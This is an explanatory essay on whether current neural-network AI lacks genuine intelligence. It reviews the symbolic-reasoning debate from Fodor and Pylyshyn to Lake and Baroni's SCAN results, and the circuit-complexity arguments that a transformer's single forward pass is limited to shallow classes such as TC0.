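# Is current AI missing something essential? The claims that it is not genuine intelligence and lacks symbolic reasoning or shallow circuits

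## What do people mean when they say that current AI is not real intelligence?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make machines do things that people do by thinking. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bender, 2026) traces the name to a grant proposal that John McCarthy and three colleagues wrote for a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth. The field developed two traditions. In symbolic AI, programmers write explicit rules, as in a theorem prover. The other tradition builds neural networks, which learn patterns from examples. The scientist Gary Marcus writes in *Deep Learning Alone Isn’t Getting Us To Human-Like AI* that the choice between them has been perhaps the field's most fundamental debate for nearly 70 years.

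Today's chatbots and coding agents run on neural networks. Many critics say these systems are not genuinely intelligent because they lack some essential component, but disagree about which one. Part of the trouble is that people confuse three questions: what a network can compute, what a trained network actually does, and what counts as intelligence. Researchers can answer the first with a theorem and the second with experiments, but the answer to the third depends on how one defines intelligence.

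### How the systems work

A neural network is a program made of many small arithmetic units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a separate number called a weight, adds the results, and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. A training procedure sets the weights, rather than a person. It runs the network on examples, measures how far the output is from the desired one, works backwards through the layers to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that error. After many such adjustments, developers usually freeze the weights and put the network to use.

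A language model is a network trained to continue text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns them into numbers. In a forward pass, those numbers go through all the network's layers once to produce one new token. The software adds that token to the text and runs the network again. Most current language models are transformers, in which the computation for each token can draw on all the earlier tokens.

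A model asked "What is 17 × 24?" can answer at once, which means computing the answer in very few forward passes. Or it can first write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, and then add them to get 408. This intermediate text is called a chain of thought, and each line can build on the one before because the model reads back what it has written. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write long chains of thought, usually by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that turn out well. Developers then surround the model with a harness, which is ordinary software that runs it in a loop, gives it tools such as web search or code execution, and checks or stores its outputs. A claim that "AI cannot do this" may be true of one forward pass but false of the model with its chain of thought, or true of the model but false of the whole system.

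### Symbols and circuits

A line of school algebra shows what critics mean by symbol manipulation:

a × (b + c) = a × b + a × c

The letters are variables, symbols that can stand for any number. Because the rule mentions no particular number, anyone who knows it can apply it to numbers that nobody has ever multiplied. Noema's *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence* gives the example of carrying a digit to the next column in long multiplication. Someone who has only memorised a long list of worked sums knows the answers to those sums but has no rule for working out new ones.

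In theoretical computer science, a circuit is a diagram of a calculation. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) describes it as a graph whose wires carry numbers and whose gates each perform one simple operation. Its depth is the longest path from an input to an output. To add four numbers, for example, one gate can add the first pair while another adds the second pair, and a third gate then adds the two results. This circuit performs three additions but has depth two, because the first two happen at the same time. Depth therefore measures how many steps must come one after another, however many processors are available.

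The steps in a neural network can be counted the same way. For a toy network with one input, two layers of four neurons and one output, Brown-Cohen and colleagues find a longest path of nine steps. For the largest Gemma 3 model, from Google, their upper bound is 11,662 steps per forward pass at the maximum text length. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps. Theorists usually allow gates that take any number of inputs at once, which removes even this small growth. The forward pass is then a shallow circuit, a computation whose number of successive steps stays fixed however long the input is.

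### Three complaints

People who deny that AI is intelligent usually mean that it is the wrong kind of thing regardless of what it does, that it cannot manipulate symbols, or that it has the wrong circuits.

The "wrong kind of thing" complaint accepts that AI has impressive abilities but denies that they amount to intelligence. The computer scientist Judea Pearl says that the machines have the abilities "but no intelligence", in a remark featured as a quote of the day in Afifi-Sabet (2026), *Deep learning has given us machines with truly impressive abilities*. Scientific American's *What’s Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence*, an essay from before the current wave, says that AI lacks judgment, which requires a system to care about the world and have something at stake in it. Bender objects to the term "artificial intelligence" because, in Bender's view, it names no coherent technology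 and relies on an ill-defined notion of human intelligence. Only an argument about what intelligence is, or in Bender's case a sound definition, could refute these objections; a test score could not. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell raises a concern that is easier to investigate in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). She says that AI does not think or reason as humans do, and that researchers need better ways to measure what it does instead.

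Critics who say AI lacks symbolic reasoning mean that it lacks a specific ability. According to a post on the blog of Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, deep networks cannot reason in ways that require storing symbolic objects, referring to them and making general statements about them. A network that reliably applied a rule to names, numbers and lengths absent from its training would be evidence against this claim. Noema's essay reports that many researchers believe networks already reason symbolically and will keep getting better at it.

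Some writers don't single out one part of intelligence as essential. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) lists the usual candidates (symbol grounding, causal reasoning, embodiment) and argues for a set of requirements that do not reduce to one another. That may be right, but it makes the claim that current AI is not real intelligence harder to test, since a system that meets one requirement may still fail the others.

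### What "shallow circuits" can mean

The complaint about circuits is the most confusing, because critics use "shallow" for charges that have little to do with one another.

One charge is that a forward pass is too shallow to reason. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, prove that on some tasks no fixed number of forward passes can beat a certain accuracy, however the model was trained. When they erased the chains of thought of open reasoning models on two sets of mathematics problems, accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. The charge therefore holds for a single pass, but it does not carry over to a model that writes out its reasoning, because each token read back adds another pass. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026) describes how longer outputs greatly widen the range of problems a transformer can solve. Refuting the charge against the whole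 system requires evidence that it can solve tasks that demand many successive steps.

Some neuroscientists make the opposite criticism, that AI lacks the brain's useful shallow circuits. Suzuki, Pennartz and Aru (2023), in *How deep is the brain?*, point out that every area of the cortex exchanges signals directly with regions beneath the cortex. Their shallow brain hypothesis is that the brain combines its deep hierarchy with a fast, massively parallel process, which most artificial networks leave out. EBRAINS's *Researchers simulate novel brain architecture for fast and flexible decision-making* describes a model with both routes, in which the fast one handles simple responses and the deep one handles harder tasks. The model shows that the combination is useful, at least on the decision task the researchers chose, but not that a network needs the fast route to be intelligent. Antikythera's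 *Ourselves* notes that a larger network of simple neurons can in principle approximate a network of complex, brain-like ones. An ordinary deep network that matched the combined design in speed, flexibility and efficiency would be evidence against the hypothesis as a criticism of AI.

The remaining criticism is that networks can learn superficial cues instead of what they are meant to learn. In Scientific American's *AI's Big Challenge*, the physicist and neuroscientist Garrett Kenyon imagines training photographs in which every dog wears a shiny tag and no cat does. The network may learn to detect tags without learning what a dog looks like, which testing it on photographs without tags would reveal. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines such shortcuts as rules that do well on standard tests but fail under harder conditions. Even a very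 deep network can learn a superficial cue, so this criticism is not about circuit depth. For language, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) concedes that earlier models often relied on misleading heuristics but holds that today's "do not rely purely on shallow heuristics". That claim still allows for a system that uses rules in one place and shortcuts in another.

### Never, not without help, or not cheaply

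Critics also differ in how much they claim. Some say neural networks can never be intelligent, others say they need something added to become intelligent, and others say only that they reach intelligence inefficiently.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue that machines can never have general intelligence because it is mathematically impossible. A trained network is guaranteed to perform well only if new cases come from the same distribution as its training data. Human life, they argue, is non-ergodic, meaning the average over one history need not match the average over all possible histories. Their example is a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6 with equal probability. Averaged over all players, wealth grows by 5% a round, yet almost every player loses about 5% a round over time. They conclude from non-ergodicity that no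 sample of past behaviour can be adequate training data.

The last step is weak, because losing a guarantee does not make failure certain, and people also learn from a past that their future does not repeat. Landgrebe and Smith's distrust of benchmarks is better founded, since a model may have seen the answers in training. That doubt does not apply to problems that nobody had solved before. But mathematics has fixed rules, and their argument is about settings that are open and changing. Long, reliable work in those open settings would count against it.

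Anyone who claims that current AI can "never" do something also has to specify the set-up. According to the theory summarised in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025), transformers without a chain of thought can solve only problems that shallow circuits can solve. With chains that grow polynomially with the input, they can solve every problem in P, the class that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time. "Can" here means that suitable weights exist, though training might not find them. In *The AI Race*, Sublime (2024) makes a more cautious claim than "never", calling deep networks "poor candidates" for general intelligence. This is a judgement about likelihood, so one success would weaken it without refuting it.

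Marcus is the main advocate of supplementing neural networks. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) reject the idea that scaling (more data, bigger networks, more computing power) is all that AI needs. They recommend neurosymbolic systems, which combine a neural network with explicit symbolic machinery. Marcus (2026) described the laboratories' adoption of harnesses and neurosymbolic tools as "absolute vindication". Whether it vindicates him depends on how much machinery a system needs to count as neurosymbolic. If any software around a model is enough, almost every product qualifies and the claim can hardly be proved wrong. A fairer test gives the same network the same problems with and without the tools. If the network did equally well without them, that would count against the need for a supplement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*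 (2026) expects the most informative evidence about scaling to come from training runs that cost $10 billion or more.

The mildest criticism is that current AI is wasteful. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) grants that scale lets systems cover far more tasks, but "at enormous computational expense". In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a program with no neural network that scored 13% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2. This was about level with the top entries of 2025, at less than a five-thousandth of the cost per task. Combining the program with a neural entry raised the score to almost 32%, which also supports supplementing neural networks with symbolic methods. The saving is striking, but a low cost at 13% accuracy does not show what 90% would cost. The criticism would no longer hold if a neural network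 matched the symbolic program's cost at equal accuracy.

### Sorting one sweeping statement

*Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (Bui, 2025) argues that general intelligence cannot emerge from current neural networks "regardless of scale". It combines several claims that need different answers.

| Bui's claim | Complaint | Strength | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
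| A system can process symbols without understanding them | Wrong kind of thing | Never | No behaviour, only a better account of understanding |
| Learning happens outside the network, which is then static | Wrong circuits | Needs a supplement | A system that keeps learning in use, through new weights or stored notes |
| Networks interpolate between examples and do not extrapolate | Shortcuts instead of rules | Never | Reliable success on cases that differ systematically from the training data |
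| Forcing data such as graphs into a standard network loses structure and efficiency | Wrong circuits | Wasteful | Equal accuracy at equal cost |

The claim about understanding rests on the Chinese Room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself in a room, using a rulebook to answer written questions in Chinese so well that people outside think he knows the language. If he doesn't understand Chinese, then a computer can also follow rules without understanding anything. A bigger rulebook would not change that, so the argument supports "regardless of scale". The claims in the other rows depend on facts about particular systems, and those facts can change. For instance, "static" describes frozen weights well but describes poorly a model that reads back its own chain of thought and works in a harness that stores its notes.

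Bui also disagrees with Marcus, applying the Chinese Room argument to symbolic programs too and doubting that neurosymbolic combinations would solve the problem. The paper's formal definition of general intelligence requires only that a system show every quality on a chosen list to some degree. Bui accepts the consequence: "In a sense, we already have AGI" (artificial general intelligence). The paper's headline claim is therefore mostly about genuine understanding.

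By December 2026 these systems could do original mathematics of the highest order. Working with the mathematician Levent Alpöge, Anthropic's Claude models had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the proof's length as 17.4 million lines of computer-checkable code. The systems were also useful in more ordinary work such as software engineering, where even Landgrebe and Smith call language models very effective when people carefully review the output. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but still saw no sign of general intelligence, because a human had guided the work.

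## Why was symbolic reasoning thought to be beyond neural networks?

The belief that intelligence requires symbols is older than today's neural networks. Its classic statement is the physical symbol system hypothesis, which Newell and Simon, two founders of AI research, set out in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* in 1976. A physical symbol system is a machine that joins symbols, which are physical patterns, into larger expressions, much as letters join into words. The machine can create, change, copy and destroy these expressions. An expression can stand for an object, which means the machine can use the expression to act on the object or to behave in ways that depend on it. An expression can also stand for a procedure that the machine can carry out. Any general-purpose computer comes close to fitting this description.

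The hypothesis is that such a system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Sufficient" means that someone could organise any large enough symbol system to be generally intelligent. "Necessary" means that any generally intelligent system will turn out, on analysis, to be a symbol system. The claim of necessity is the one that bears on neural networks, but it does not rule them out, because an intelligent network would refute it only if researchers looked inside and found no symbol system. Newell and Simon compared their hypothesis to the doctrine that all living things consist of cells, and they accepted that evidence could disprove it.

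### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

In the 1980s neural networks came back into fashion under the name of connectionism. Connectionists proposed that the mind is a network of simple units joined by weighted connections, and that it works without storing or operating on structured symbols. In 1988 two cognitive scientists, Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, answered with an argument that critics of neural networks still use:

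1. Thinking a thought means being in a mental state that represents something. Both camps accepted this.
2. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
3. The explanation is that the two mental representations consist of the same parts in a different arrangement, just as the two sentences do.
4. A connectionist network has no representations with parts, unless it implements a symbol system.
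5. So the mind is not a connectionist network, except perhaps in the sense that a network is the hardware on which a symbol system runs.

To show what unsystematic knowledge would look like, Fodor and Pylyshyn imagine learning a language by memorising an enormous phrase book. The learner might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers who can say one can say the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn are "prepared to bet" that animals are systematic too, since it would be odd if a creature could learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle, but could never learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger.

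Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection to networks is easiest to see in an encoding that one connectionist had proposed. To represent John loving the girl, the network uses one unit for John-as-lover and another for the-girl-as-loved. To represent the girl loving John, it needs two different units, for the-girl-as-lover and John-as-loved, and the unit for John-as-lover has no more in common with the one for John-as-loved than with any other. Such a network could learn both thoughts, but it could just as easily learn one without the other. The systematicity of human thought would then be an accident, and Fodor and Pylyshyn thought it was far too regular to be one.

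This argument is narrower than its reputation suggests. It concerns how human minds work and does not imply that a network cannot process symbols. Fodor and Pylyshyn noted that nobody disputed that networks can do so, since any computing machine can be built from simple threshold units. They instead posed a dilemma for connectionists, which *Systematicity redux* summarizes. A network that cannot explain systematicity is an inadequate theory of the mind, and one that explains it by implementing a symbolic "language of thought" is no alternative to the symbolic theory.

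### Smolensky's reply

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky tried to find a middle position between the two. He replied that Fodor and Pylyshyn had failed to appreciate distributed representations, in which a pattern across many units, rather than a single unit, stands for each thing. Smolensky's *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems* describes a method, the tensor product, for giving such patterns parts.

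Marcus (2003), in *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of the book *The Algebraic Mind*, which first appeared in 2001, works through a small case. Write John as the list 110, and the role of agent (here, the one who does the loving) as 011. Multiplying every number in one list by every number in the other gives a grid of nine numbers that stands for "John is the agent". The method extends to a whole thought. Let 001 stand for the girl and 100 for the role of the person loved, make a second grid from those two lists, and add the grids together:

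```
John loves the girl      The girl loves John
      0 1 1                    1 0 0
      0 1 1                    1 0 0
      1 0 0                    0 1 1
```

To find the lover, we multiply each row of the left-hand grid by the agent list, 011, and add up the products. The three rows give 2, 2 and 0, which is John's list, 110, doubled. Doing the same with the right-hand grid gives 0, 0 and 2, which is the girl's list doubled. Both thoughts use the same nine units and the same four lists, and no unit is reserved for John as the lover.

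So at least some networks can have representations with parts. Defenders of the symbolic view replied that a network that processes such structures according to their parts is implementing a symbol system. Smolensky disagreed, and wanted connectionists to find new ways to formalise the ideas that the symbolic tradition had already formalised. Marcus pointed out that a tensor product only records which value belongs to which variable, and that a network needs further machinery to apply a rule to those variables. Even if a good encoding exists, training may not find it.

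### Marcus and the number that ends in 1

Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, moved the argument from what networks can represent to what they can learn. The book gives the simplest version of the example:

| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| 1010 | 1010 |
| 0100 | 0100 |
| 1110 | 1110 |
| 0000 | 0000 |
| 1111 | ? |

People consistently answer 1111. A standard network of the time, trained on numbers that end in 0, generally answered 1110. More examples of the same kind would not help, because they would also end in 0. The 1998 version lists every even number from 2 to 30 as five binary digits, and the last digit is always 0.

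The cause lies in backpropagation, the training method that works backwards from the error to adjust each weight. The network has one input unit and one output unit for each digit, with a layer of hidden units between them. In simplified form, the adjustment to a weight that leads into an output unit is proportional to

(target − output) × activity of the sending unit

where the target and the output are those of that one output unit. For the last digit the target is 0 in every example, so training pushes this unit towards 0 whatever the input. Errors on the other three digits do not enter the formula. Marcus calls this output independence. Something similar happens at the other end of the network. The input unit for the last digit is always 0, so its activity multiplies every adjustment by zero, and the weights leading out of it keep their random starting values.

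The network therefore learns to copy three digits and to output 0 for the fourth. Although the digits share the hidden units, the network has to learn the step from hidden units to output separately for each digit. By contrast, a program that follows the rule f(x) = x substitutes 1111 for x and returns 1111, even if no earlier input had a 1 in the last place, because the rule applies to the input as a whole.

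Marcus tested whether the network failed only because its last unit had never been switched on. He gave a network two tasks, copying a number and inverting it (turning each 1 into a 0 and each 0 into a 1), with an extra input unit to signal which task to do. He trained it to invert all 16 four-digit binary numbers, but to copy only those that ended in 0. The network still could not copy 1111, even though the last digit had taken both values many times during training, in both the input and the output.

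Marcus rejected the simple claim that networks cannot follow rules. A tiny network can implement the copying rule if a single unit encodes the whole number by its level of activity and connects to a single output unit with a weight of 1. It then copies every number, including numbers absent from its training, but the same design prevents it from learning arbitrary pairings, such as names and telephone numbers. The answer 1110 is mathematically consistent with the examples, in which the last digit is never 1, but it differs from what people infer.

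Whether a network generalises a rule therefore depends partly on how its designers encode the input. *Invariance, encodings, and generalization* (2021) proves a result of this kind for a broad class of learners, including neural networks trained in the usual way on certain encodings. Suppose a learner must accept two-letter words whose letters match, such as AA, and reject words such as AB. If Y and Z never occur in training, swapping them in the second position leaves the training data unchanged. A learner unaffected by such a swap must give YY and YZ the same score, so it cannot accept one and reject the other. In the experiments, a network with a separate unit for every letter could not generalise beyond its training set, but it partly succeeded when the letters were encoded as overlapping patterns.

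People seem to need very little evidence to pick up such patterns. Marcus and colleagues played seven-month-old infants two minutes of artificial sentences such as "ga na ga" and "li ti li", then tested them with new syllables. Infants who had heard this ABA pattern looked longer towards the speaker when it played "wo fe fe" than "wo fe wo", which suggests that they noticed the change. Connectionist psychologists replied that the experiment shows that infants generalise well, but not that they use rules to do it. The mechanism they use might also be learned.

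### SCAN and the trouble with "jump"

By the late 2010s, networks were far larger and could translate languages. The cognitive scientist Brenden Lake and the linguist Marco Baroni wanted to know whether the networks had also become systematic. In *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018), they trained recurrent networks, the main language networks before transformers, to turn simple commands into sequences of actions. "Walk twice" becomes WALK WALK, and "walk left" becomes LTURN WALK. This miniature language, SCAN, has 20,910 commands. The networks' scores depended almost entirely on which commands Lake and Baroni held back for the test.

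| Commands held back for the test | What the network had to do | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| A random fifth | Handle new commands much like the old ones | 99.8% |
| Those that need 24 actions or more | Produce longer sequences than any in training | 20.8% |
| Combinations with "turn left" | Combine a phrase it had practised only on its own | 90.3% |
| Combinations with "jump" | Combine a verb it had practised only on its own | 1.2% |

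A person who knows what "walk twice" means and then learns "jump" understands "jump twice" straight away. The networks almost never managed this, although they had practised "jump" by itself and the other verbs in every kind of combination. They scored well on "turn left" because its action, LTURN, also occurs in commands like "walk left", so they had practised producing it in different settings, whereas they had practised JUMP in only one. As in Marcus's example, what a network had learned about one output did not carry over to another that a person would treat in the same way.

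Five years later, Lake and Baroni reported in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023) that a network could do it. The network was a small, standard transformer with no symbolic machinery. They changed its training to meta-learning, in which a network practises learning new tasks instead of practising a single task. Each training episode presented a few worked examples from a new miniature language, followed by questions about it. In one episode "dax" might mean a red circle and "fep" might mean "three times", so that "dax fep" called for three red circles. In the next episode the same words meant something else, so memorising their meanings was useless. The network had to infer each word's meaning from the examples and then recombine the words.

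After about 100,000 such episodes, Lake and Baroni tested the network and 25 people on a language that was new to the network. The people's answers followed the language's rules 80.7% of the time, and the network's did so 82.4% of the time. The network also made mistakes similar to theirs, partly because its training answers included typical human errors. The same method raised the score on the "jump" test above 99%, but it did not solve the test with longer sequences.

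This result refutes the claim that a standard network cannot generalise systematically. But the network was trained on the same skill that the test measured, using exercises generated by a symbolic program. People don't get 100,000 lessons in invented languages, though they do get years of practice with a real one. The training also mattered more than the type of network, since later work found that newer architectures do not become systematic just by training on perfectly systematic data.

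### Learned or built in?

While Lake and Baroni were working on this, large language models made the academic dispute public. In 2022 Jacob Browning, a philosopher, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in Noema that critics of neural networks kept mistaking temporary obstacles for permanent limits. In the 1960s the supposed limit was that networks could not solve non-linear functions, which backpropagation made possible. Later it was the need for huge amounts of hand-labelled data, until researchers found ways to train networks on unlabelled text. Browning and LeCun expected symbolic reasoning to prove a temporary obstacle too. They agreed that human-like AI must be able to manipulate symbols, but denied that designers have to build the ability in. They favour the view that symbols are cultural inventions, like maps and rituals, which people learn to use.

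They admitted that the models of 2022 were unreliable. When users asked the image generator DALL-E for a beagle in a pink harness chasing a squirrel, it sometimes drew a pink beagle or put the harness on the squirrel. As in the John-and-the-girl problem, all the parts were present but in the wrong arrangement.

Marcus replied in the same magazine that a system might learn to manipulate symbols, and that nobody had ever denied it. He claimed that something has to be innate, either symbol manipulation itself or some undiscovered mechanism for acquiring it. He sorted systems into those that have symbol manipulation built in, as programming languages do, those that can acquire it with the right training, and those that cannot fully acquire it even then. He put the deep learning of 2022 in the last group, with some caveats. Part of his evidence was that Minerva, then a leading mathematical model,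 still struggled to multiply four-digit numbers after training on billions of tokens.

The two sides were closer than their tone suggested. It is hard to dispute that something must be innate, since every network starts with an architecture and a learning rule, so that point settles little. They mainly disagreed about whether neural networks can learn to manipulate symbols. On that question, the evidence since then supports Browning and LeCun. Claude models helped produce the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Aaronson describes, which consists of computer-checkable code in which every line must obey exact logical rules. A proof checker reported any step that failed, but the models had to learn to write the steps.

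Other critics have made stronger claims than Marcus, and later results contradict them more clearly. Walid Saba argues in *No Generalization without Understanding and Explanation*, published in Communications of the ACM, that no increase in size or training data will let deep networks reason about every x. According to Saba, a network that evaluates 3 × (5 + 2) looks for the most similar expression in its training data, while a symbolic program applies the rules of addition and multiplication and so can evaluate any such expression. Formal proofs contain many statements about every x, so a model that writes valid new proofs is doing what Saba said could not happen. Looking up similar examples would not explain how it gets each step exactly right.

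### Which premises still stand

Lake returned to the debate with four other cognitive scientists in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025). The paper argues that neural networks now show the abilities that once counted as evidence for symbols in the human mind. Networks can combine familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, for example by writing a proof about prime numbers in Shakespearean verse. They also produce new structures. About 67% of the sentences written by GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had a grammatical structure that appeared nowhere in its training data. Networks can also learn some new tasks from a few examples. If networks can do all this, people's ability to do it no longer shows that people think in symbols.

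That undermines the step in Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument from systematic behaviour to symbolic parts. They wrote of their explanation that "there don't seem to be any others on offer". There is now another explanation, which is that a network can become largely systematic because its training rewards it for being so. *The New Associationism* (Rothschild, 2026) similarly concludes that the success of deep learning defuses the old argument that gradual, error-driven learning is too limited to account for human abilities, though there is still room for debate about how systematic the resulting models are.

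The claim that human thought is systematic has also weakened slightly. In Lake and Baroni's experiment, people broke the rules of a simple invented language about a fifth of the time. Griffiths and colleagues add that people, like language models, let their knowledge of the world interfere when judging whether an argument is logically valid. But these are lapses in a general ability. Nobody has found a speaker who understands "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John", which Fodor and Pylyshyn thought impossible.

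Marcus's proof still holds for the networks it describes, but transformers are not among them. A transformer applies the same weights at every position in a text, and its attention mechanism can fetch a token from one position for use at another. If each digit is a separate token, a transformer that learns to copy digits in one position can apply this to the others, which Marcus's network could not do. Griffiths and colleagues liken attention to the way a computer looks things up in memory, a procedure central to symbolic computing. The difficulty remains for tokens that never occur in training, but these are rare when the training text contains trillions of tokens.

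This comparison with computer memory leads back to the dilemma, which nobody has refuted. Today's networks may be systematic because they have learned to implement a symbol system. Griffiths and colleagues leave this open. They report that researchers have found symbol-like mechanisms inside language models, and expect the truth to lie somewhere between a plain implementation and something entirely different. The answer matters a great deal for the theory of the human mind. If the networks do implement symbol systems, Fodor and Pylyshyn were right about the mind's architecture, and Newell and Simon's hypothesis survives too. But the dilemma is a weak criticism of AI, because a network that implements a symbol system can reason with symbols.

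In *Whither symbols*, Griffiths and colleagues accept that a change of capitalisation or a misspelling can still alter a model's behaviour in unexpected ways, and that networks remain less systematic than people, though the gap is "smaller than ever before". They also grant that networks show these abilities only after training on material that symbolic systems produced, including language, mathematics and computer code. A child learns a language from roughly 10 million to 100 million words, while large models train on trillions. Networks trained on as little data as a child gets do not yet have strong symbolic abilities. Marcus's argument that a little built-in symbolic machinery would make learning more efficient may therefore still be right, even though his doubts about whether networks could learn to use symbols at all now look mistaken.

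## Is a language model too shallow a circuit to reason?

The dispute over symbols is about what a network can represent. Another criticism, almost as old, is about how many steps a network can take before it has to answer. This criticism goes back to *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book by the AI researchers Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert.

A perceptron is an early neural network with only one layer of adjustable weights. In Minsky and Papert's version, the input is a grid of black and white points. Each of many detectors takes some of the points as input and outputs 1 or 0. The perceptron outputs "yes" if the weighted sum of their outputs is above zero. Minsky and Papert proved that such a machine can tell whether the number of black points is odd, a task known as parity, only if at least one detector takes the whole grid as input.

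The proof supposes that there are n points and that each detector depends on at most k of them. Parity depends only on how many points are black, so averaging the machine's total over all rearrangements of the points doesn't change any answer. The averaged total is a polynomial of degree at most k in m, the number of black points. It must be negative when m is 0, positive when m is 1, negative when m is 2, and so on up to n, so it changes sign n times. A polynomial of degree k can change sign at most k times, so k must be at least n. For example, with two points and detectors that each depend on one point, the polynomial is a straight line, which can't go from negative to positive and back.

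A second layer solves the problem. One unit fires if at least one point is black, another fires if at least two are, and so on up to n. The network then adds their outputs with alternating signs. Three black points give 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, and two give 1 − 1 = 0. The extra layer lets the network count first and then use the count. Minsky and Papert wrongly suspected that research on deeper networks would prove sterile, but the modern argument about language models still uses their method of fixing the shape of a network and proving what it cannot compute.

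### Three classes of circuit

The modern argument sorts problems by the circuits that can solve them. A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so theorists consider a family of circuits, one for each input length n, and ask how size and depth grow with n. In all three classes that matter here, the number of gates may grow no faster than some fixed power of n. He and colleagues set out the differences in a table, which this one condenses:

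| Class | Gates | Depth | Examples of what it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC0 | AND, OR and NOT, with any number of inputs | Constant | Add two long numbers |
| TC0 | The same, plus majority gates | Constant | Count, sort, multiply, compute parity |
| NC1 | AND, OR and NOT, with at most two inputs | Grows with the logarithm of n | Evaluate any logical formula |

A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1, which makes counting possible in a single step. AC0 lacks such gates, and mathematicians proved in the 1980s that it can compute neither majority nor parity. Everything in TC0 is also in NC1, but no one knows whether NC1 contains anything that TC0 does not, and much of the case against language models depends on that question.

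Some tasks look sequential but can be done by a shallow circuit. At school, people add long numbers from right to left because each carry may depend on the one before. A carry reaches a column if some column to its right produces one and every column in between passes it on. A circuit can check all these possibilities at once, with one layer of AND gates and one OR gate. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* lists multi-digit addition among the things a transformer of fixed depth cannot compute, which contradicts the fact that addition is in AC0. So when a model gets long additions wrong, the cause is something other than a lack of depth, such as what it learned in training.

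### Why one forward pass is in TC0

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0 in one forward pass. They assume that the network stores each number with a precision of about log n bits, where n is the number of input tokens. That is enough to record a position in the text but far too little to squeeze the whole text into one number. In outline, the reasoning goes as follows:

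1. Take any operation that reads a few of these numbers, such as comparing two tokens. It reads some multiple c of log n bits, so it has only about n^c possible inputs. A circuit can store the answer to every one of them in a lookup table, which takes a constant number of layers and a polynomial number of gates.
2. Attention also has to average information from up to n positions. Adding n numbers at once requires counting, which is why the circuit needs majority gates.
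3. Every position in the text does this work at the same time, so a longer text makes the circuit wider but no deeper.
4. The circuit for the whole network stacks these pieces, one set for each layer. The number of layers is fixed, so the total depth is fixed too.

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys such results and shows how much they depend on the assumed precision. If the number of bits per value stays constant as the text gets longer, the network can no longer average evenly over a long text, and the class of problems it can solve shrinks to AC0. Such a network cannot compute parity, and the proof does not rely on any conjecture. He et al. note that on long random inputs it does barely better than chance at parity. If the number of bits instead grows logarithmically with the length of the text, parity is easy again. Actual models use a fixed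 16 or 32 bits, but their texts are also limited in length, so both assumptions are idealisations.

Earlier proofs allowed the circuits for different input lengths to be unrelated. Such a family of circuits can "solve" even problems that no computer program can solve, because someone could build the right answers into each circuit. Merrill and Sabharwal also ruled this out by showing that a single program with very little memory can produce the circuits for every length, which allows a direct comparison with ordinary algorithms.

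Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that transformers' weakness comes from doing most of their work in parallel, which also makes it practical to train them on enormous amounts of text. They speculate that any equally parallel architecture will have similar limits, and call this the parallelism tradeoff. They also mention the possibility that the restriction helps learning by leaving fewer solutions to search through, though they have no evidence for this.

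### Five cups

A shallow circuit seems unable to solve a kind of shell game. Five cups stand in a row, someone reads out a long list of swaps, and the player has to say where each cup ends up.

| Swap of positions | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 and 3 | B C A D E |
| 1 and 5 | E C A D B |

The final row depends on the order of the swaps, not just on how often each one occurs. If the swap of 2 and 3 came before the swap of 1 and 2, the final row would be E A B D C. The obvious method is to keep a running state, the current order of the cups, and update it after each swap. A thousand swaps then take a thousand successive steps.

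Working in parallel makes this much faster. One helper can merge the first two swaps into a single rearrangement, in which the first cup goes third, the second goes first and the third goes second. Other helpers merge the remaining pairs at the same time, then merge the results in pairs, and so on. A thousand swaps become one rearrangement in ten rounds. This method puts the problem in NC1. But each doubling of the list adds another round, whereas the depth of a TC0 circuit can't grow with the list.

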